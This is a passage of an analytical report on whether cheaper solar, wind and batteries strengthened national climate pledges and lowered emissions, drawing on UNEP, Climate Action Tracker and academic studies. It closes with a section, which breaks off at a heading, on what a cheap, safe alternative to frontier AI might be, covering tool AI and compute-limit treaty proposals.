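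UNEP adopted this path in 2026 because it no longer thinks the world can follow the old one, which barely exceeded 1.5 °C. The change makes the pledges look closer to the goal. If states meet all their pledges, including the conditional ones, emissions in 2035 will be 16 gigatonnes above the new path, compared with 25 gigatonnes above the old one.

### Whether the pledges follow the building

Costs fell throughout the period, but pledges seem to have improved more between the first and second rounds than between the second and third. If costs were the main influence on pledges, the third round should have brought at least as large an improvement, since batteries had also become cheap by then. Falling costs may still have mattered, because a government that has already promised to clean up its power stations must look for further cuts in steel, farming or aviation, where cheap solar panels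 help much less. Three rounds are also too few to separate the effect of costs from that of a pandemic, a war in Europe and three changes of government in Washington.

The gap between pledges and existing policies is more informative. According to Tandon and Keating, UNEP estimates that the policies in force when states adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to just under 4 °C of warming, so the first pledges went well beyond what governments were already doing. In 2026 the pledges imply only 0.2 °C less warming than current policies. Governments may have caught up with their promises, or they may now promise little beyond what they already expect to happen.

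Some pledges clearly fit the second description. Tandon and Keating report that Turkey and Russia will probably cut emissions faster than they have pledged, while the United Kingdom and Canada will probably fall short. Andorra's latest pledge raises its 2030 target for the renewable share of its own electricity generation by ten percentage points, to 80%, but by one count that share was already 94% in 2022.

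China's pledge matters far more. In September 2025, Dawn reports, China promised to cut its emissions to 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035. UNEP expected at the time that Chinese emissions would peak in 2025 and that existing policies would lower them by 0.3 to 1.4 gigatonnes by 2030, because renewable power was growing faster than demand for electricity. China emits about 15 gigatonnes a year, so that is a cut of 2 to 9%. At the upper end, China would nearly meet its pledge five years early without any new policy. Cheap solar power very likely made the pledge larger, but it may have done so by changing what Chinese officials expected to happen anyway, rather than by making China more willing to give something up.

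### What the same money would have bought

In *Bringing climate policy up to date*, Wachsmuth and Anatolitis (2018) asked how much more governments could pledge without spending more. They compared cost projections published in 2014 and 2015, when governments were writing their first pledges, with projections published between 2016 and June 2018. They assumed that each government would keep its planned budget and spend all the savings on more of the same technology.

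| Technology | Cost per MWh expected for 2030, before Paris | Cost per MWh expected for 2030, after Paris | Extra capacity by 2030 for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $62–187 | $30–155 | 21–78% |
| Onshore wind | $41–118 | $20–101 | 20–85% |
| Offshore wind | $92–233 | $59–130 | 40–69% |

If the cost of a solar farm falls by 52%, the best case here, the same money buys about 2.1 times as much capacity. The table shows a smaller gain because governments build over many years and pay higher prices at the start. Wachsmuth and Anatolitis averaged the gain over three five-year periods and got 1.78 times as much. They concluded that a government could afford another 0.2 to 0.9 gigawatts for each gigawatt of wind or solar power in its pledge. The earlier forecast by Trancik's team falls inside that range, at 41% more solar capacity for the same money.

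To illustrate the possible effect on emissions, they imagined a country that had pledged 15 gigawatts of solar power and 3 million electric cars. Under mid-range assumptions, reinvesting the savings would avoid another 10.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and save more than $700 million in fuel. Across the full range of cost projections, the extra cut could be from 3.7 to 17 million tonnes a year.

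The calculation is sound, but it assumes that governments keep their planned spending when prices fall, which a test of the first view would need to show. If a government has budgeted 100 for one gigawatt and the price falls to 60, it can build 1.67 gigawatts, or it can build one gigawatt and spend the other 40 on schools. NewClimate Institute (2020), which later applied the method to Argentina, states explicitly that lower costs allow higher ambition if the government maintains the investment it originally intended.

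Wachsmuth and Anatolitis also inferred which prices each government had used from the dates of the pledges and the projections then available, without checking. Their ranges mostly reflect differences between regions, and they left out the cost of strengthening power grids. The German Environment Agency commissioned the work, with the stated aim of supplying arguments for stronger pledges. Many pledges also had no renewable energy component to scale up. NDC Partnership's *Tripling Renewables* (2025) reports that about 45% of parties mentioned renewable energy in their first NDCs, though the share has grown since.

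### Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico

In *Decreasing costs of renewables*, researchers from Fraunhofer ISI, a German innovation research institute, and NewClimate Institute examined how governments had responded to the falling costs. They chose Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico, which were due to revise their climate pledges in 2020. For each country, they calculated how much it could add to its pledge because renewables had become cheaper, then discussed the result with officials and others involved in energy planning. They asked whether planners knew how far costs had fallen, whether energy plans and the revised pledge took the new costs into account, and whether the government meant to raise its targets. The team held a workshop in Jakarta in March 2020, but the pandemic moved the Argentine and Mexican meetings online.

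In Mexico, forecasts of what wind power would cost in 2030 had fallen by 77% since 2015, and those for solar power by 74%. But the team found no sign that any of the three governments was making its targets more ambitious as a result. Renewable projects often paid higher interest rates than fossil fuel projects, and fossil fuel companies frequently blocked them. Fraunhofer ISI's press release also describes energy policy in the three countries as largely separate from climate policy and sometimes in conflict with it. If the officials who plan power stations hardly consult those who write the NDC, cheaper solar panels may never affect the pledge.

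*Decreasing costs of renewables* (Eckstein, Kurdziel, Nascimento and colleagues, 2020) concludes from the three cases that falling costs alone are "no silver bullet". Cheap solar farms don't necessarily make a whole power system cheaper, because the country may also need new transmission lines and a more modern grid. Eckstein and colleagues still expect the arguments to shift in favour of renewables as costs continue to fall.

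Another limit is that cheaper technology could have strengthened Argentina's headline target only slightly, even if the government had reinvested all the savings. Argentina had promised to keep its emissions to 369 million tonnes in 2030 if it received outside help. The team calculated that lower technology costs alone could bring this down to between 351 and 356 million tonnes, a reduction of only 4 to 5%. Power stations are only one source of emissions, and much of Argentina's total comes from cattle and cleared land.

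This assessment came just before the revisions. That December, Argentina adopted a limit of 359 million tonnes, this time without asking for help, and it later lowered the limit to 349 million. Mexico kept its promised cut of 22% but measured it against a higher forecast of emissions, so its 2020 pledge allowed more emissions than the old one. Since both countries could buy the same cheap panels, the contrast supports the team's view that domestic politics affects whether lower prices lead to stronger pledges. But Argentina's new target also shows that finding "no sign" in mid-2020 didn't rule out change.

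Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico produce large amounts of fossil fuel, so the findings may not apply to a country that imports most of its energy. Solar power has also become much cheaper since 2020. The study is still the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers asked planners about costs instead of guessing their effect from the result.

### Why some states pledge more than others

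Another way to look for causes is to compare many countries, as *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) does for the first pledges of 170 countries. To compare rich and poor countries' pledges, it scores each one by the warming that would follow if every other country matched that country's effort. There are different fairness rules for defining equal effort, and the score uses the one most favorable to each country.

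Countries that were more democratic or more vulnerable to climate change made more ambitious pledges. Those that had a higher GDP or earned more from coal made weaker ones. Differences in public opinion mattered less, and the most influential of these was how far people held cosmopolitan values rather than putting their own nation first.

None of the six hypotheses that Tørstad and colleagues tested concerns the cost of clean technology, and their method would have had trouble detecting its effect. If cheap panels had improved every country's score by 0.3 °C, the differences between countries would be unchanged, so a comparison of countries would find no effect. The method could detect the effect of local differences in cost, such as those caused by sunshine or interest rates, but the study didn't include any. The absence of falling costs from its findings is therefore not evidence against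 the first view.

The result for coal could reflect economic cost, domestic conflict, or both. A country that earns a lot from coal gives up more income by cutting emissions, and it also has mine owners and miners who will fight the cuts. Tørstad and colleagues mention both explanations, along with the loss of government revenue, but a single figure for coal income can't be used to separate them.

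Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, used the same score to study the second round. She asked whether a country's new pledge depended on what similar countries had promised the first time:

second pledge = θ × peers' average first pledge + β₁ × own first pledge + β₂ × national characteristics + error

A positive θ means that countries with ambitious peers became more ambitious themselves. She found this pattern among countries in the same region, countries with similar levels of democracy and countries that vote alike in the UN General Assembly. Countries with similar incomes diverged in ambition. Belonging to the same international organisations or negotiating groups made no difference, which counts against the idea that climate talks themselves produce the peer pressure.

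Like Melnick's work on climate laws, these results count against the idea that governments do less when others promise more. But falling costs could produce the same pattern. Neighbouring countries often have similar climates and interest rates and buy panels from the same importers, so cheaper solar power might lead several of them to raise their pledges at about the same time. Van Coppenolle adjusted for income, democracy, vulnerability and fossil fuel earnings, but not for the price of clean energy.

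Aldal's *Exploring the problem structure of policy making* examines the arguments made by the five states that it identifies as having strengthened their pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Aldal sorted the arguments in national statements to the UN climate conferences and in government press releases from 2021 and 2022, using the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger had drawn from free-riding and from distributive conflict. All five governments used both kinds of argument. They talked more about collective action when they addressed other governments than when they addressed their own citizens, and more in 2022 than in 2021. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, referred to domestic conflict more often than the other three.

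Delegates are expected to talk about common effort at UN conferences, so their speeches there are a poor guide to motive. Five countries in two years are too few to support a general rule, and a study of states that raised their pledges can't show what held back those that didn't. Aldal mainly shows that governments describe the problem in both ways.

Even without coding speeches, it is fairly clear that a change of government, rather than a fall in costs, prompted Australia to pledge more. Its first pledge was to cut emissions by 26 to 28% between 2005 and 2030, and the conservative government kept that target through the second round. Labor won the election in May 2022 and raised the target to 43% within a month. Solar panels cost practically the same in June as they had in April. Cheap renewables probably helped Labor set the higher target, since its plan relied heavily on them, but the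 previous government had faced the same prices and kept the lower one. The United States followed the same pattern on a larger scale, making a strong pledge under Joe Biden and leaving the agreement under Donald Trump.

These cases suggest that low costs mostly matter to governments that already want to act, because cheap solar power lets them afford a larger pledge. Low costs have much less influence on governments that depend on coal companies or their workers for support.

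### What states agree to build and what they agree to give up

At their yearly climate conferences (COPs), states also adopt goals for the world as a whole. In December 2023, at COP28 in Dubai, they called on one another to help triple the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. The same decision called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. Unlike the renewable goal, this call set no amount by which states should cut their use of coal, oil or gas by any particular year, though it referred to reaching net zero emissions by 2050.

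The difference also appeared in the NDCs. Tandon and Keating cite a count in which only a third of the new pledges submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for the transition away from fossil fuels.

At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, around 80 nations signed up to a target of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Electric cars and heat pumps make this possible, and it is more attractive now that batteries are cheap. But the target doesn't limit coal use, so a country can move towards it by charging electric cars from coal power stations. The conference also failed to adopt its main political statement, the "Antalya pact", which the Turkish and Australian hosts had drafted.

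The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries highly vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours. Carbon Brief reports that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or to increasing climate finance, the money that richer countries provide to poorer ones. The EU considered the text too weak on fossil fuels to adopt and wanted it to mention a "roadmap" for the transition, a voluntary plan that Brazil had started as host of the previous conference.

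Many developing countries blame the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) present these countries' side in *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In their account, many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though they thought it was weak on finance and already favoured European priorities, but the EU threatened to walk out unless it got its wording on fossil fuels. EU ministers said 130 countries supported the roadmap, but negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. One delegate accused developed countries of hypocrisy for demanding an end to fossil fuels while arranging to buy gas from Africa.

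Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources for what happened in closed meetings, and their sympathies are plain. Still, the two accounts agree that the EU insisted on including the fossil fuel wording in the pact and that many other states refused to accept a pact that included it. Some small island states and some of the least developed countries sided with the EU, and Panama took a different position from most of the developing world, so the split was not simply between rich and poor.

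The contrast between building and giving up is easy to overstate. UN climate decisions need consensus, so a few states can block a text that most support, whereas the 80 nations behind the electrification target didn't need anyone else to agree. But the tripling goal of 2023 also needed consensus and got it. Saudi Arabia could accept that goal at little cost, because a solar farm at home frees more oil for export. A worldwide move away from oil would cost it much more. For a country that imports coal, building solar farms and burning less coal are nearly the same promise. They are very different promises for a country that depends on fuel sales, and cheaper panels widen the difference.

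States disagree over finance for a related reason. Solar panels cost much the same everywhere, but governments in the riskiest economies pay far more to borrow the money for them. When such a government asks for finance before it agrees to give up coal, it is partly asking for help making solar power as cheap at home as it already is elsewhere.

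## Whether falling costs helped states cut emissions and meet their pledges

Falling costs could have affected how much clean energy countries built, how much fossil fuel it displaced, and whether governments kept their pledges. Cheaper solar, wind and batteries have clearly helped countries build more clean energy. Their effect on emissions is smaller and more recent, and varies widely by sector.

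### What the world built and what it emitted

Between 2013 and 2025, the world added three times as much renewable power capacity as forecasters in 2015 had expected, and seven times as much solar capacity. These UNEP figures come from a report by the news agency Xinhua, *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* ("UNEP: global emission cuts are working but still too weak", 2026). The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that promotes a net-zero economy, reports in *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that renewable capacity has almost doubled since 2022. On its current path, capacity would reach about 10,000 gigawatts by 2030, about 900 gigawatts short of the tripling goal that states set in Dubai.

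Emissions have not fallen along with costs. In 2025 they were 58.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. This was 0.1 gigatonnes less than in 2024, with an uncertainty of 5.5 either way, according to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reprints. Even that small drop did not come from solar power. Carbon Brief reports that emissions from land use fell by about 0.5 gigatonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires, while carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%.

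The longer trend is more encouraging, because emissions growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and the middle of the 2010s to 0.8% a year since 2016. If the old rate had continued for another ten years, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 gigatonnes higher. Solar and wind power may account for most of that difference. UNEP estimates that they avoided 4.1 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, although some of those solar and wind farms already existed in 2015, and the estimate depends on what people would have built instead. Slower growth in China's economy and a switch from coal to gas in several countries also held emissions down.

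Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 gigatonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 gigatonnes, four times as much.

UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts it at 2.7 °C and describes government action as having stalled for five years. Solar module prices fell by two-thirds during that time, but the stall is weaker evidence against the view that low prices reduce emissions than it may seem, because a projection changes only when events differ from what modellers expected. If they already assumed in 2021 that solar power would keep getting cheaper, the later price fall would not have changed their estimate.

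### How solar power can add to coal instead of replacing it

Suppose a country gets 100 units of electricity from coal and 20 from solar. Demand grows by 5% a year and solar output by 20%. In the first year demand rises by 6 units, but solar rises by only 4 because it starts from a much smaller base, so coal has to supply 2 more. Coal use rises for four years, to about 104 units. In the fifth year solar adds 8.3 units while demand grows by 7.3, so coal use starts to fall.

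China and India seem to have reached this point in 2025. Between 2015 and 2024, emissions from power generation rose by 53.7% in China and 34.6% in India, according to Outlook Business, even though both were building solar farms quickly. In 2025, electricity generation from fossil fuels fell by 56 terawatt hours in China and 52 in India. NE Herald's *Fossil fuel decline in Asia shifts global balance* reports that this was the first time this century that both fell in the same year.

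The Chinese drop is more convincing than the Indian one. ETC points out that China's electricity demand was still growing by about 5% a year at the time, whereas mild weather had held down demand in India. A hot summer could push Indian coal use up again.

Worldwide, solar farms generated 636 terawatt hours more in 2025 than in 2024, while coal plants generated 63 terawatt hours less. Most of the new solar power therefore met new demand. If coal or gas plants would otherwise have met that demand, the solar power kept emissions lower than they would have been, even though fossil emissions kept rising. This is why UNEP can credit solar and wind with preventing 4.1 gigatonnes of emissions despite the rise.

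Demand is one of several obstacles. Electricity is only one form of energy, and generating more of it doesn't cut emissions from a lorry that runs on diesel. ETC calculates that clean power met all of the growth in electricity in 2025 but only about 40% of the growth in total energy demand. When one country buys less coal, coal also becomes cheaper for other countries, which may burn more of it. Existing coal plants are harder to undercut than new ones. In the United States, where gas had become more expensive and demand was growing, coal plants ran more in 2025. Climate TRACE (2026), a group that estimates emissions partly from satellite data, found that the rise in American power emissions cancelled out the fall in China's.

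Pakistan shows how fast solar power can displace fossil fuels when demand on the grid is not growing much. Solar's share of its electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of liquefied natural gas due in 2026 and 2027, according to bne IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*. Pakistani buyers were replacing an expensive imported fuel. A country that mines its own coal and has miners' jobs to protect has less reason to cut back so quickly.

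### Sectors with and without a cheap substitute

If cheaper substitutes help states cut emissions, emissions should have fallen most in the sectors where clean technology became cheap. ETC estimates that clean electricity could cut around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power generation and road transport. The other 40% comes from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, where clean methods cost more or are still at an early stage.

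The difference has physical causes. Steelmakers use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore as well as for heat, so cheap solar power replaces only part of what the coal does. Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide whatever fuel they use. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and cattle produce methane when they digest grass.

The European Union has the clearest figures. EUbusiness reports these changes from early estimates by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office:

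| Part of the EU economy | Change in emissions, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas and heat | −45.3% |
| Mining and quarrying | −33.3% |
| Manufacturing | −16.0% |
| Households | −14.7% |
| Services | −11.9% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −5.9% |
| Transport and storage | +10.9% |
| Construction | +11.4% |

Transport and storage here means businesses such as airlines, shipping lines and hauliers. Private cars count under households, together with boilers.

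Emissions fell almost three times as much in energy supply as in manufacturing, and nearly eight times as much as in farming, which is about what one would expect if cheap substitutes matter. But policy also differed between sectors. EU power companies have had to buy most of their emission permits since 2013, while steel and cement makers received many of theirs free and farmers need none. Power companies also can't move production to another continent to avoid the carbon price. Some of the fall in manufacturing emissions came from factories that produced less after gas prices soared in 2022. The figures support a link between cheaper technology and emissions cuts, but the power sector had both cheaper substitutes and stronger carbon pricing, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

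The pattern is weaker in the rest of the world. Power was the only sector whose global emissions fell in 2025, by just 0.3%, according to EU data reported by Argus Media. The pattern is less clear in early figures for the first half of 2026. *Transportation Sector Largest Source of Emissions Growth in 2026*, published by Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reports that emissions fell in manufacturing and shipping as well as power, and rose most in road transport.

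Emissions from road transport are still rising, even though electric cars are considered one of the successes. Electric cars made up 4.4% of global car sales in 2020 and 22% in 2024, according to Systems Change Lab, and ETC expects 27% in 2026.

Most of the explanation is that cars last a long time. People will buy about 23 million electric cars in 2026, but the world has around 1.4 billion cars, so a year's sales can replace at most 1.6% of them. People will also buy more than 60 million cars with combustion engines, and they are driving more. The European Environment Agency finds that growing traffic has outweighed the gains from efficient and electric vehicles in Europe since 1990. Electric cars have had a visible effect in the Nordic countries, where they have been popular for longest and where Climate TRACE reports that road emissions have dropped. Norway became the leader by exempting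 electric cars from heavy purchase taxes well before they were cheap, which fits the view that policy came first.

Road transport suggests that emissions take ten years or more to fall after a cheap substitute arrives, even when buyers like the product. So a test that stops in 2025 will probably understate how much the recent fall in battery prices can reduce emissions.

### Who is on course for 2030

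Governments wrote most of their current 2030 targets in 2020 and 2021. According to a summary by Japan Beyond Coal, a campaign group, UNEP's 2025 report projected that seven G20 members would meet theirs with existing policies and rated nine as off track or uncertain. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott and colleagues, 2026) used the reports that governments must now file under the Paris Agreement. It found that five of 14 G20 members were heading towards their targets and that, of those, only Australia was doing so by cutting emissions.

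Other countries can be on course without cutting anything because their targets are so loose. Russia promised to keep its emissions below 70% of their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already put them there. Turkey promised to stay 41% below a forecast of its own emissions, which still lets them grow to 695 million tonnes, about a third more than in 2020. (They rose by another 4.2% in 2025.)

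NDTV reports that India also reached its goal of 50% non-fossil power capacity five years early and will probably exceed its promised 45% cut in emissions intensity (emissions per unit of economic output). An economy that grows by 6% a year from 2005 to 2030 becomes 4.3 times as large, so even with 45% lower intensity, its emissions would be 2.4 times what they were. A poor country has good reasons to choose a target like this, but meeting it is little evidence of restraint.

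China pledged to reach 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that mark in 2024. Cheap panels made the solar part of that pledge easy to keep. China's 2030 target for carbon dioxide per unit of economic output has been much harder to meet, because heavy industry grew quickly after the pandemic.

The European Union set itself a demanding target of cutting emissions 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. It has achieved about 40%, so it still has to cut a quarter of what remains. Progress has slowed. *EU greenhouse gas emissions rose in 2025, data shows* (Weise, 2026) reports a 1% increase in 2025, after a 17% fall over ten years. Argus Media cites data showing a 0.2% decrease instead, but neither figure is close to the pace of cuts the EU needs. The EU has already done much of the work in electricity, which was the easier part.

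The United States had promised to cut its emissions to about half their 2005 level and has now abandoned the promise.

The progress reports are little help in judging why any of this happened. Elliott and colleagues note that Argentina, Russia and Saudi Arabia listed no policies, and that no G20 member estimated the effect of every policy it listed. The reports' emissions data also end in 2022, and most of the trends start in 2018, so they include the pandemic but miss the years when the most solar power was built.

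### Whether joining a treaty lowered emissions

Judging what a treaty achieved requires knowing what its members would have done without it. Countries that accepted binding targets under Kyoto can't simply be compared with those that didn't, because rich democracies were the most likely to accept them, and many were already moving towards lower emissions for other reasons.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a working paper presented at a conference on the political economy of international organisations (PEIO), tries to address this in two steps. It first tests which characteristics predict that a state will take on a strict commitment. Income and democracy do, but size and vulnerability to climate change don't predict it in the way one would expect if states had joined to protect the climate. It then builds a synthetic control, a comparison group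 of states outside the treaty, weighted so that its emissions moved like the members' emissions before the treaty. If the treaty worked, the members' emissions should fall below this group's afterwards.

Kyoto members' emissions ended up about 25 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, relative to 1990 levels. After adjustment for income and democracy, that gap disappears, and members' emissions are an estimated 0.9 points higher. Nearly every state made a commitment under the Paris Agreement, so the paper compares 40 states that made strict pledges with states that made looser ones. From 2016 to 2022, the strict group's emissions were 1.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

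The paper concludes that neither treaty lowered emissions, but its estimates are too imprecise to support that. The standard error on the Kyoto estimate is 8.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 16-point cut to an 18-point increase. Kyoto's target was an average cut of only 5%, which this test could not have detected even if every member had fully complied. For Paris, the plausible range runs from a cut of about 8 points to an increase of about 5, which rules out a dramatic cut by 2022 but not a smaller, useful one.

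Even a perfectly precise test would miss some effects. If the Paris Agreement encouraged all states to do more, whatever the form of their pledge, the test would not detect it because both groups would have changed together. Similarly, German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap for everybody, including countries with no binding target, and a comparison between members and non-members would miss this effect. The paper also excludes from this comparison China and India, where cheap solar power has mattered most, and four other large recipients of money from a Kyoto scheme for projects in developing countries.

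To check that the method can detect an effect, the author also applies it to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs and strongly warm the climate. There is a clear effect in this case: states with strict commitments emitted less HFC each year, by about 12% of their 1990 level. The author attributes this to enforcement. Under Kigali, states can punish a country that breaks the rules by restricting its trade in these chemicals, without hurting the others. Under Kyoto or Paris, they can retaliate only by emitting more, which harms everyone.

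This is a reasonable explanation, and it fits the trouble with punishment in the ten-state model. But cheap substitutes could also explain the effect. Companies already sold replacements for many uses of HFCs, and the industry is tiny compared with coal and oil. European rules may account for some of the effect too, since many of the states in the strict group are EU members. According to the EEA, HFC emissions in the EU have fallen for ten years in a row because of the EU's own phase-down, which began before governments had negotiated Kigali.

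Researchers can avoid the selection problem in an experiment by assigning the rules. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment in which Scott Barrett and a colleague in Germany had groups of players contribute chips to prevent a shared disaster. In some groups, players reviewed one another's pledges, as states do under the Paris Agreement. They set higher goals and pledged more than players without the review, but contributed barely more. The result matches the record of rising pledges and stalled policies quite well. However, the players faced no pressure from a coal industry or voters, and the cost of contributing didn't fall as they contributed more.

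### Which national policies produced large cuts

Stechemesser and co-authors (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, studied national policies instead of treaties. They collected about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022, covering electricity, industry, buildings and transport. They used an algorithm to search emissions data for sudden drops that similar countries didn't share, and only then checked what the government had done around that time. Most evaluations instead start with a policy and test whether it worked.

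Researchers found 69 large drops in emissions, 63 of which came within two years of a new or stricter policy. UNEP cites this result in its 2026 report, according to Xinhua. The 63 drops totaled 0.6 to 1.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. Most involved several policies at once, often including a tax or another price on emissions. In the British power sector, for example, a minimum carbon price came alongside stricter pollution rules, subsidies for renewables and a plan to close coal plants. Subsidies or bans on their own seldom produced a visible drop.

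This way of working reduces selection bias, because the search doesn't begin with governments that were proud of their policies. Comparing each country with others also removes shocks that hit everyone, such as the 2008 financial crisis. But 63 out of 69 is less impressive than it sounds. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, any three-year period in a given sector would contain at least one policy about two-thirds of the time. Many of the drops would have had a policy nearby even if policies did nothing. (The drops that followed a deliberate package, as in Britain, are more persuasive than the overall count.)

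The method can also miss a policy that works slowly. Germany's feed-in tariff would look unimportant by this standard, since its main effect was to lower costs around the world over two decades.

Neither study can measure what falling costs achieved, because solar panels became cheaper for every country at about the same time and both methods deliberately remove whatever all countries have in common. Stechemesser and co-authors do find that large emissions cuts usually needed government action, even while clean power was getting cheaper. Cheap renewables may have made that action more effective. A carbon price closes a coal plant sooner if something affordable is ready to replace it, and the British government could probably not have closed its coal plants so quickly without gas and wind power.

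### The American withdrawal

Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. This is a rough test of two claims. If states cooperate only while others do, some of the remaining members should have weakened their pledges or left. If cheap clean energy no longer needs political support, Americans should have kept building it.

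No wave of withdrawals followed. Governments kept submitting new pledges, though partly because they were late. By the end of March 2026, 104 of the 180 parties with active pledges had filed new ones with targets for 2035, according to *The new NDCs for 2035* by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. By October, about two-thirds of all countries had done so. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C to expected warming. Its estimate of warming under all countries' 2030 and 2035 targets didn't change in 2026.

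Climate Action Tracker accuses Canada and New Zealand, as well as the United States, of rolling back climate action. Canada ended its carbon tax on consumers in 2025, and New Zealand weakened its methane target the same year. Both governments had domestic reasons, as the Canadian tax had become very unpopular and New Zealand's governing parties had promised farmers relief before Trump returned to office. American policy may have made these decisions easier to defend, but there is little sign that it caused them.

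All this fits the view that domestic politics drives climate policy, and it counts against the idea that states are following anything like a trigger strategy. The withdrawal may still have had an effect, since the new pledges were weak and some governments might have promised more if the United States had stayed. States may also still be free-riding, because, as Kennard and Schnakenberg argued, other states wouldn't react to a withdrawal under the simplest form of free-riding either.

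The cost of clean energy in the United States did not jump when federal policy changed, so the change gives some idea of how much policy was helping to cut emissions. The Mail & Guardian reports that UNEP raised its projection of American emissions in 2030 by about 1 gigatonne after the policy reversals. That is roughly a sixth of what the country emits now. The increase is a modeled estimate that reflects weaker rules for cars and power plants as well as lost subsidies. Still, its size suggests that cheap substitutes were not enough by themselves.

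The ETC judges that federal action has kept the American transition from accelerating but has not ended it. Electric cars lag furthest behind, at about 11% of new car sales in North America in 2025, compared with 30% in Europe and 56% in China. The federal tax credit for buyers ended that September.

Solar and wind farms in the United States have not yet had to compete without government support. The law that Congress passed in July 2025 ended their tax credits, but developers who started construction by 4 July 2026 can still claim them and generally have until the end of 2030 to finish. Other projects must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Grid batteries keep their credits if construction starts before 2034. Much of what American companies are building in 2026 therefore still has federal support, and the deadline gave them a reason to start early. States such as California also require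 clean power, so even the farms that open after 2030 will not show the effect of cost alone.

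## What a cheap, safe alternative to frontier AI would be

Cheap solar and wind power helped most in electricity, where they could replace coal directly, and did little in sectors that have no cheap substitute. Whether the climate record offers any guide to AI therefore depends on what would replace frontier AI. Some people who hope for a safe alternative want a different product, AI that is narrow or closely supervised but still gives most of the benefit. Others want the same powerful, general systems, built so that people can trust them. This second option requires a lower safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an AI system safely instead of as fast as possible.

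### AI that stays a tool

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a detailed case for a different product, "tool AI", which doesn't fully combine three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He wants governments to block systems that do combine them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three at the level of the most capable humans. AlphaGo is tool AI because it plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else. A small language model also qualifies because it can discuss almost anything, but not very expertly, and it doesn't act by itself.

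Aguirre thinks such tools can supply almost everything people want from AI. He argues that medical researchers need better instruments more than they need a machine to replace them. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost", but thinks waiting is worth it because almost everyone could still benefit afterwards. People who are seriously ill now may not live long enough to receive those cures.

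The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its draft treaty relies on a similar substitute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft, under which states would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could keep running, and applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. MIRI's *Summary* adds medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation to the permitted uses.

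Some valuable systems would fit well within these limits. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. That is very roughly 10²⁰ operations, well below the level at which monitoring would start. New general-purpose models would be much more restricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum allowed. Aguirre's example of a limit is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so even people who favour this kind of substitute disagree about how much it should be allowed to do.

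Neither proposal supplies what AI companies most want to sell. By Aguirre's account, they hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. A tool that needs a person to direct it makes workers more productive but doesn't replace them. Many voters might prefer that, but an investor counting on full automation would lose a lot of money. AI companies are in a position a little like Saudi Arabia's in the climate talks, since the substitute doesn't replace their income.

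Aguirre wrote in March 2025, when autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As such systems spread, tools will have to replace something customers already use, which is harder, much as existing coal plants were harder to undercut than new ones.

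It is also hard to keep an AI tool limited. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that a general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A developer can give a question-answering model access to other software and let it act, whereas a solar farm can't be turned into a coal plant. Some narrow tasks are also hard to do with a narrow system. Self-driving cars are one of MIRI's exemptions, but Aguirre points out that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. He also thinks some narrow tools, such as an expert system for virology, are dangerous enough to need strict regulation.

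### Powerful systems made safely

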